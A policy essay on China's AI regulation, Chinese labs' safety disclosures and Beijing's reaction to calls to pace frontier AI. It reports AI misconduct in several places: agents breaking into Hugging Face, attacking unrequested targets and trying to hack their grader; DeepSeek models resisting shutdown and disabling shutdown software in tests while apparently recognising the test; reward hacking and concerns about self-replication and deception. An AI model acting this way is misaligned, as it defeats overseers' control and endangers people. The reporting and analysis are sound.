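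Developers also have to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The word "improve" sets no minimum standard, much like the phrase "effective measures" from 2023. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, sees the policy mainly as guidance on how to run pilots, test products and build the necessary infrastructure, aimed at governments, state enterprises and large platforms that are starting to use agents.

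A binding standard on AI agents may follow. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including basic safety requirements for agent applications, and told drafters to consult widely and keep strictly to the timetable. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that in late July standard setters also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools.

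The mandatory standard's likely contents appear in a 90-page report on agents that TC260 had published earlier in the year. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee identified 11 threats and concentrated on near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. It also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, both of which would help address loss of control. But the standard's title refers to agent *applications*. If the drafters follow the title closely, the standard may not cover agents that a laboratory is still testing, as OpenAI's models were when they broke into Hugging Face.

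The rules on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies completed in April 2026, were revised in much the same way as the 2023 rules. The December draft would have required a human to take over in emergencies, such as when a user had suicidal thoughts. The final version requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact, which is much easier to do with millions of users. The agencies also limited the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which excludes tutoring bots and office assistants.

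Officials tightened the protections for children while loosening the rest of the draft, as they also did with political content. They banned virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and required parental consent for users under 14. Such a ban has an obvious cost for companies with young users.

### Why there is still no comprehensive AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 promised to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature. The 2025 plan dropped that promise and mentioned only advancing legislative work for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led one group of scholars in drafting a model law, argued that the legislative effort was changing approach rather than stalling. Zhang's argument was that lawmakers could add AI provisions to existing laws, for example by updating the road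 traffic law for assisted driving. They could also pass narrow rules quickly and attempt a comprehensive law later.

Sheehan describes Chinese regulators' method as *xiao, kuai, ling*, "small, fast, flexible". Each regulation covers one problem, such as recommendation algorithms or fake video, and reuses tools from earlier ones. Much of the detail goes into technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260 and its yearly governance frameworks to stay influential without a new statute.

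Opponents of an early law mostly worry that it would be too rigid. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions for unified legislation were "not ripe" and that a systematic law could not keep up with the technology. Wang Xinrui likewise prefers "small-incision" laws that deal with typical risks. *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a 2026 Fudan University report by Yao Xu and colleagues, observes that the major AI powers, including China and the United States, tend to avoid early legislation to keep room for innovation.

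Supporters reply that the present rules leave gaps. According to one proposal in Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments*, the national laws on data and personal information each cover only one element of AI. Cities such as Shanghai have their own AI regulations, but these rank too low in the legal system to govern products that operate nationwide. The firm AFD China takes a middle position in a newsletter on Mondaq, favouring sector rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. It would eventually move registration and security assessment into higher-level law to make them easier to enforce.

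The Fudan report also gives a good argument against waiting, though it does not use it to call for a law. It says new technologies are hard to govern because rules lag behind innovation and because, by the time the harm is visible, society may depend on the technology too heavily to control it without unacceptable disruption. AI Plus makes the second problem worse, because a law passed after the 2030 target is met will have to regulate systems already in use across the economy. Flexible rules therefore help only if regulators can tighten them before society becomes that dependent.

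Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang's university have already proposed AI laws of about 30 pages. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page proposal that would set principles and leave the detail to later regulations. It would ban uses such as manipulating minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and would give people affected by AI specific rights. It would also limit the state's own use of AI, which the Party may find harder to accept than limits on companies. Zhejiang University also had a draft by October.

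These drafts don't necessarily mean stricter rules. One draft, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires human supervision and audits in one article and promises state support for computing power in the next. Zhang and a colleague, He Jiaxin, have also proposed exempting some developers of open-weight models from registration. To qualify, developers would have to be non-profit, publish risk assessments and fix weaknesses, among other conditions. Fixing weaknesses would be hard once other people had downloaded the model.

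Official interest in an AI law revived in 2026. In March the minister of justice, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation, and in May a vice minister called comprehensive AI legislation one of the year's priorities. Caixin reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, with safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle.

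The country's main economic planner made the announcement, which suggests that the law will organise support for the industry as well as restrain it, in keeping with the doctrine. The phrase "whole life cycle" is more interesting, because a model's life cycle begins with training, which the 2023 rules largely left alone. Wang gave no date and did not say what developers would have to do during training.

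### What the rules have cost

The rules have hurt companies, mostly those trying to launch products. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released many of them soon after the rules took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had approval by 4 September. Sheehan describes a second delay, in which companies that had applied waited several months for an answer. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses of the technology.

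Newer rules have also led companies to take products off the market. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some large platforms suspended human-like role-play features while they reviewed the new compliance requirements. The companies' loss of sales is clearer than the loss to users, because the suspensions may be temporary and some of the features may have been harmful.

China's AI industry has performed well despite these costs. Mint, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States, and that China led in AI publications, citations and patent grants. Yao Xu and colleagues cite the same index as showing that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The gap had been very large in 2023, when the CAC wrote its rules.

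In June 2026, Sheehan used this record to argue that a country can regulate AI and still compete, in response to Americans who say that regulation would let China take the lead. President Trump had just signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government could test powerful models for 30 days before release. For three years, Chinese companies had faced compulsory tests and much longer waits, and they had largely caught up during that time.

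The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that regulation helped. Sheehan says regulation did not cause the catch-up. He mainly credits China's supply of researchers and companies such as Alibaba that have the engineers and equipment to build at scale. He attributes recent American gains to greater access to capital and computing power. If differences in talent and resources largely decide who leads, an industry can do well whether its rules are helpful, harmless or moderately damaging.

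Counting models cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If the rules had prevented one in ten notable Chinese models, China would have produced about 39 in 2025 without them, but an industry that produced 35 would still look successful. The count also leaves out companies that left generative AI in 2023. To measure the rules' effect, a researcher would need to compare similar companies that faced different rules, or the same companies before and after a rule change while other conditions stayed the same. The comparison over time would be difficult because the 2023 rules coincided with an economic recovery, tighter American chip controls and a worldwide rush into AI.

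Regulators probably kept the burden of compliance down by learning more about the technology. Sheehan notes that the CAC's staff had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but learned a good deal from years of meetings with companies and reviews of test results. As a result, enforcement became faster and more reasonable. This gives some support to the view that safety and development can go together over time, because a rule that is burdensome in its first year may be much less so by its third.

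China's rules have also done little to slow AI development because the most demanding ones apply when a company offers a model to the public, while the research exemption covers the work that makes models more capable. A censor's test can delay a chatbot's release by three months without delaying the training of its successor. China's success is therefore decent evidence that a country can test and register AI products without falling behind. China's experience provides very little evidence about the effects of limiting how fast companies can train stronger models, because China has not tried such a rule.

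### Rules that fit the doctrine and rules that do not

Officials who believe that safety and development support each other find some rules easy to accept, such as technical standards for connecting agents. These standards cover how an agent identifies itself, describes its abilities, finds other agents and calls tools. A common identity code would help regulators trace an agent that misbehaves and let agents from different companies work together. Neither the CAC nor MIIT has to give up much for a standard like this, and SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that officials plan to make the identity code mandatory after pilot projects.

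Rules that keep technology under Chinese control are also easy to accept, because dependence on foreigners is a security risk under the doctrine. Just over two weeks before the agent policy appeared, the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The company's investors may have lost money, but officials could describe the decision as good for both security and national development.

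The Chinese state will accept a serious delay to AI development when the Party's control of information is at stake. It allowed no new chatbots for months in 2023, although officials knew that American companies were far ahead. This is the best evidence against the idea that China always puts growth first. A government that held back its whole chatbot industry then could presumably hold back a dangerous model now, if it considered the danger comparable.

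So far, China's binding rules give little sign that the state is willing to regulate frontier risks. An early technical document for the 2025 standards mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed the reference before publishing the draft standard and did not restore it in the final version. Another 2025 standard, on responding to AI emergencies, mentions frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. In 2026, Z.ai was able to publish GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, despite the model's hacking skills.

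Political fears explain only part of this, because regulators have no test for loss of control as simple as the one for forbidden answers. AI Safety in China notes that TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026. That work may produce better tests. Until then, regulators enforcing a strict rule on loss of control would have to rely on judgement, and a company could reasonably complain that it did not know how to comply.

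One binding rule does apply to research. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions required universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work begins. An earlier draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries made the rule stricter by removing that phrase. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The ministries have therefore accepted the principle that someone may stop an AI project before it produces anything.

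It is unclear how often that will happen. The organisation that wants to do the project usually carries out the first review itself, and MIIT's research institutes are still working on standards for judging the risks. A committee inside a company would need unusual independence to stop its employer's most valuable model while rival companies continued and local officials counted agents towards a 90 per cent target.

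## What Chinese AI companies do about safety, and why

Chinese companies also take voluntary safety measures, which are a fair test of the precondition claim. If safer models won customers, developers would have reason to advertise their safety results as they do their coding scores, but they rarely did so until autumn 2026.

### The count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine releases had a result by launch, and the firm found no safety disclosure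 for 813.

A model counted towards the 3.6 per cent if even a single test result was published, before or after launch. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) is therefore too generous in describing these models as released with a published safety report.

According to the news site Arab 48, the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. They looked for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or ways around a model's safeguards. They did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

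Counting each size separately lowers the percentage. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, it counts as disclosing results for one release in eight. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name versions differently. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6 per cent cannot show how much less open Chinese developers are than American ones.

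The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how anyone counts sizes.

Companies may have run safety tests that they haven't published. Public chatbots have to pass the CAC's tests, and DeepSeek says publicly that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. But Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. A company may keep quiet because its results are bad or because nobody asks for them. Either way, it probably doesn't expect publishing them to bring in much business.

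The laboratories are more open about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a June 2026 paper that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained hard towards an imperfect goal. Companies need little outside encouragement to work on the problem, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests writes bad code. This work is therefore one of the better examples for the claim that safety and development progress together.

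### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen AI companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the signatories promised that by February 2025 they would develop policies for scaling up their models responsibly.

Zhipu seems to have missed the deadline. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The closest equivalent was the framework for open-weight models that Zhipu published with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline.

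The institute graded all three Chinese companies D or D-minus, but its highest grade for any company was a C, and every company did badly on plans for controlling superintelligence. Its reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, which make Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. So the Chinese companies did better in areas covered by state rules than in those where they had only made promises.

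The domestic pledge dates from December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, part of a research academy under the industry ministry, coordinated it, and 17 companies endorsed it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the security company Qihoo 360 and a ByteDance subsidiary among them. The signatories proposed a system for testing models during development.

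In an article that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Elmgren, Singer and Guest say that the pledge's terms largely mirror what companies elsewhere had promised. The China Media Project cites the pledge as an example of outsiders imagining that Chinese and Western ideas have converged. One reason for doubt is that the word for "safety" in the pledge's title, *anquan*, can also mean "security". At least five of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count had signed the pledge, but 21 months later none of them had published dangerous-capability tests across all three areas for a frontier text model.

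### What the measures of autumn 2026 cost

Five of the companies did noticeably more about safety in the autumn of 2026. The measures in the table come mainly from Thorbecke's account, and the costs are estimates based on what each measure involved.

| Company and model | Measure | Capability given up | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | Filtered hacking material out of the training data; published an 81-page system card with outside tests | Some hacking skill | Probably small |
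| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's cyber capabilities | Some hacking skill | Probably small |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security, then released the weights in stages | None | Some delay |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Paid for an outside assessment that it could not block | None | A fee, and perhaps some foreign customers |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Added guardrails and kept the more powerful version closed | Perhaps a little | Possibly a gain |

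Tencent and Moonshot deliberately gave up some capability. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) says that Tencent removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data, and kept "defensive" content. The loss seems narrow. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that, in Tencent's own tests, Hy4 beat its August preview on 12 tasks, including programming, and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent may have improved other things between the preview and the final version, though, so the comparison does not show how much capability the filtering removed.

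Tencent uses Hy4 to power its workplace assistant, and few office workers will miss these skills. Security teams might miss them, because defenders also use reverse engineering and penetration testing.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Tencent's system card was the first from a major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. The Israeli-American start-up Alice and Beijing's Fangcun AI did the evaluations. This must have cost little relative to Tencent's latest reported capital spending of 52.8 billion yuan.

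Tencent removed a skill that criminals could misuse, but it was less cautious about self-improvement, which might make its models harder to control. In August, it had announced that the Hy4 preview helped develop itself by proposing training methods, running experiments and using the results in later rounds. The company presented this "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop" as an achievement.

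Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, which delayed public access to the weights and let the company review security first. It did not reduce the model's hacking capabilities.

According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro and agreed not to revise or block the findings. In doing so, it accepted a risk to its reputation. Concordia AI covered five areas of risk and found the August version substantially safer than the April version. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but it sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. Concordia AI also warned that skilled attackers could bypass the safety improvements.

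The fee was surely trivial for a company that had recently raised about $15 billion, but the finding about shutdown could hurt its business more. The Israeli news site Ynet expects the finding to make DeepSeek's expansion abroad harder, and notes that the United States, Australia and the Czech Republic already restrict or ban its models in government systems. But the assessment came months after the August version, so it could not have delayed that version's release.

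Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed may have been both the safer choice and the more profitable one. A closed model is harder to misuse, and customers who want it have to pay Alibaba. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that companies that publish their weights give up revenue in return for wide adoption.

### Regulation, customers, reputation or concern

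Expected regulation explains the timing of these measures fairly well. TC260 published its third governance framework in September 2026, and in November the NDRC promised a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that observers who think Beijing dismisses AI risk miss how much regulation it is already planning. A company that has already learned to test for dangerous capabilities will find a later rule easier to follow. It may also help write the rule, since companies take part in drafting standards.

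Regulation does not explain well why companies publish the results. SemiAnalysis notes that the September framework sets no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, and a company that only wanted to please the CAC could send it the results without publishing them. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents, for example, require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

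The state can also make companies less open. Zhipu published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down. The company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases. Colville concludes that even laboratories that want to disclose such information need the government's permission.

Some of the caution about releasing weights may have come from trade officials. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by the American think tank CNAS (2026). The options included barring public release. On 16 October the ministry published 40 proposed additions to China's list of controlled technology exports, many of them in AI, and required exporters to register these technologies immediately. Alibaba may therefore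 have kept its best model closed to protect the public, its own revenue or a national asset.

Foreign customers explain more of the publicity and of the attention to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that British and American government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July. Three months later, Moonshot limited its newest model's offensive abilities. The timing doesn't prove that the testing led to the limits, but Moonshot knew that foreign governments were examining its models. A Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese models cites an American test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

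Chinese developers would lose a good deal from such restrictions. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that, during a visit by foreign experts, an industry source told a Beijing newspaper that the exposure might help Chinese models win customers such as Apple and Walmart. Safety tests can ease some of these buyers' worries, but they do little about the fear that a Chinese company must obey the Party.

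The sales explanation fits DeepSeek's assessment less well, because a company interested only in foreign sales would have kept the right to suppress a finding that its model resists being shut down. DeepSeek may have wanted a longer-term reputation for honesty, or it may have wanted to find out whether its model resists shutdown.

Reputation probably matters to all five companies. They acted within a few months of one another, after a summer of widely reported incidents, and none would have wanted to look careless beside its rivals. All of their measures were visible to outsiders, as one would expect if the companies cared mainly about reputation. But journalists can only report measures they know about, which partly explains this pattern.

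Real concern is the hardest explanation to test, because it would lead to many of the same actions as the other explanations. The best evidence for it comes from DeepSeek, whose founder had already put his name to a paper warning about untrustworthy agents. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that making recursive self-improvement safe for the whole world will require international cooperation. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back work it thought dangerous even though no customer or regulator would notice. None of the five measures involved this, and Tencent advertised that its model had helped to develop itself.

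The most likely explanation is that the incidents made the danger vivid, regulators and foreign buyers made a response worthwhile, and the companies chose measures that placed little burden on them. Their behaviour supports a modest version of the precondition claim, in which a developer adopts safety measures when the burden is small and regulators or important customers are paying attention.

### Who pays for safety research

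Most of the research that might make safety cheaper needs funding from outside these companies' product budgets. An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk says that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", and that people who care about AI risk mostly treat it as a hobby. The essay estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety.

China has rich people who could pay for such work. American billionaires hold about four times as much wealth as Chinese billionaires, but American charities received about 27 times as much as Chinese charities in 2023 ($557 billion compared with $21 billion). The difference in billionaires' wealth therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

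The Charity Law of 2016 is part of the explanation. It puts charitable work under the Party's leadership and encourages giving to causes the state already recognises. Companies provided 77 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023, whereas individuals gave most of the money in the United States. Health and education together received 62 per cent of Chinese donations, and scientific research about 10 per cent. A donor can give to an established hospital or university much more easily than to a small group with an unusual theory about how AI might escape control.

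Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under another 2016 law, foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before the law. Within a few years, they were getting the same share from Chinese sources.

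That leaves the state as the main funder. It backs the largest institutions that work on AI safety, but none of them works mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, producing about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research, though it also builds its own models. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards, so the lab's research can quickly become a standard. This arrangement is less suited to questions that no official has yet recognised as important. ChinaTalk's essay makes this point from experience: in 2019, many ideas now close to the mainstream sounded like science fiction, and independent researchers could pursue them without political approval.

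Companies pay for help with another part of safety work, registering their products, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the vendors who provide it. More than 6,000 companies are on the government's approved list, while SemiAnalysis counted nine leading developers. Vendors who help with registration therefore have hundreds of potential customers for each developer that might order a test for loss of control.

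The official tests also determine what these customers want. Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that compliance takes employees many hours, the overwhelming majority of them spent on political content and social issues. Companies that have to spend so much on one kind of safety may have less money and attention for the others.

Outside testers such as Fangcun AI and Concordia AI can also get work testing frontier models. But a tester who depends on developers for income has a reason not to alarm them. DeepSeek promised not to block Concordia AI's findings, which reduces this problem for one report, but DeepSeek can still hire a different tester next time.

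Fangcun AI avoided the conflict in October by testing another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers added an instruction to allow shutdown, though the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test.

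Such unpaid work is good publicity for a firm that sells evaluations. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, said the aim was to highlight problems common to the industry, and that independent tests also help the organisations that deploy AI. But Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, so it could test only what DeepSeek had already released. Without a developer's permission, an outside group can't examine a model still inside the laboratory, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

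This way of paying for safety favours work with an identifiable buyer. Regulators want tests for forbidden answers, businesses want protection from leaks and fraud, and developers want reports that reassure customers. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported, based on its monitoring of frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Funding may not be the only reason, since loss of control is also a harder technical problem. But a young researcher in China who wanted to spend years learning to detect a model that hides its abilities would have few options besides a poorly funded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs.

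## How the doctrine handles calls to slow AI development

A call to slow AI development is a harder test of the doctrine than any rule on chatbots, because a country that slowed down would be accepting less development in return for more safety. When China held back the release of its chatbots for months in 2023, its companies kept training better ones, but a slowdown at the frontier would also slow the training of new models.

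### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

In February 2026 Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, interviewed Zeng Yi about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. A few months earlier, the supporters of an open letter, including some of the field's pioneers, had called for a temporary prohibition on developing it. Zeng had already called for a pause in giant AI experiments by signing the 2023 letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

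China Daily printed excerpts from the interview in English. Zeng's argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence would not be a tool like earlier technologies, because it might think for itself in ways that people could not follow.
2. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably fail to give it human values.
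4. The result might be irreversible.

He concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick success.

Zeng also expects superintelligence to become conscious and "life-like". Many people will doubt this, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a system with no inner life could still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. The remedy is weaker. Zeng would like AI to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, but nobody knows how to produce these or test for them. He told the Security Council in 2023 that giving superintelligence practical reasons to protect people might take decades. If so, slowing down "a bit" would not be nearly enough, and his premises would support the open letter's prohibition better than they support his own conclusion.

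Officials ask for equal emphasis on development and safety. Zeng puts safety first, as Xi did for nuclear power in 2014. He also says developers should not weaken a model's guardrails for fear of losing capability, so he accepts that safety may reduce capability, a tradeoff missing from the official formula. He thinks the countries with the most advanced AI, which in 2026 were the United States and China, have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development.

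He limits these departures to superintelligence. For privacy leaks and disinformation, he thinks developers can keep up by repeatedly attacking, repairing and retesting their models, which is close to the official view. He also praises China for coordinating development and safety, and presents his own position as a continuation of that policy. This may be tactful, but it is also a reasonable reading of the formula, since *tongchou* allows planners to trim either goal, including development, to fit the other.

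Zeng helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and MIRI reports that all three have expressed fears about superhuman AI. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". However, none of the three has the authority to give companies orders.

### Amodei's proposal

The proposal Beijing had to answer came from the United States. In July 2026, according to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Dario Amodei used the same word on 12 September.

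Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which many agents worked together, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet.

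Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now considers current models a "gold mine" for such research, and thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training. He wants companies to slow the growth of capability enough for safety work to keep up, in three steps:

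- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they can verify that everyone complies.

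Chinese officials could have accepted much of this in their own terms. Amodei describes pacing as building AI at a "balanced rate" that secures both its safety and its benefits, which is very close to the doctrine of advancing development and security in step. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law would even require a slowdown if safety had fallen behind and work on it could not be sped up.

But Amodei attached conditions. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed to prevent one: restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers.

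### The replies from Beijing and Washington

*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, replied on 13 September that the essay was a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The newspaper also argued, as quoted by CNA, that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, an argument that depends on the risk being real.

The next day *China Daily* responded to the support that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had given the idea, calling the three men's appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editors compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global".

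The foreign ministry was vaguer. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" AI development together. He was answering a question about Amodei's essay, according to the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), so the ministry had not raised the subject itself.

Some critics focused on Anthropic's financial interest. According to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University connected Amodei's position with commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a crackdown on distillation would help it against those competitors. That interest is a good reason to examine the conditions closely, but it is a weaker objection to the first step, which lets outsiders see Anthropic's own mistakes.

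President Trump rejected restraint just as firmly. On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. In posts quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. European governments also said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump's claim that a slowdown would help China came within days of Chinese state media calling it a plot against China.

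Both accusations cannot be right about the same measure, but the proposal contained several measures with different effects:

| Part of the proposal | Whom it slows | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Any company in which they find serious problems | Little |
| Limits on progress in democratic countries | Mostly American companies | Shrinks it |
| Coordination with China | Both countries | Depends on the terms |
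| Chip controls and action against distillation | Chinese companies | Preserves or widens it |

Trump's complaint fits the second row and Beijing's fits the fourth. The two are connected. Suppose again that American models score 10 and Chinese ones 8, and that both improve by 2 points a year. This time, Chinese companies gain 1 point from their own research and another by learning from American models, which lets them make up half the gap each year. If American companies slow to 1 point a year, Chinese progress falls to 1.5 points in the second year and 1.25 in the third. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.25 over the same three years.

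The first half of that result supports the argument in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow China. A claim by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics makes this more plausible. He says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a set of interviews with specialists, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. The second half helps explain why Amodei wants both pacing and export controls. Pacing without the controls would give up most of the American lead, but the controls give China a reason to refuse.

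### Objecting to a slowdown or to an American lead

The quoted Chinese replies mostly object to an American lead rather than to slowing AI development itself. Someone who objects only to an American lead could accept a slowdown on fairer terms. The editors complained about containment, exclusion and monopoly, and Guo complained about confrontation, but none of them argued that the most advanced models should improve as fast as possible.

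Their silence on that point proves little, because attacking the conditions was easier than discussing the principle. On the Trivium China Podcast, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer describes one of the Chinese responses as a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown with the United States or its laboratories. Much in Chinese policy also conflicts with any slowdown, including the AI Plus targets and the belief that falling behind is itself a danger.

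If Beijing refused a fairer offer, its objection would be to slowing itself rather than to the terms. The United States could propose to slow first, to relax chip controls in return for inspections, or to draft the rules with China from the beginning. No government made such an offer in the autumn of 2026, and with Trump opposed to pacing altogether, Chinese leaders never had to decide whether to accept one.

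China might have less to lose from a slowdown than Chinese replies to such calls suggest. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each new development by whether it brings human-level general intelligence closer. A factory that installs today's models under AI Plus would not need next year's models sooner. A slowdown limited to the most powerful systems would therefore leave much of China's plan intact and give officials more time to manage the spread of AI.

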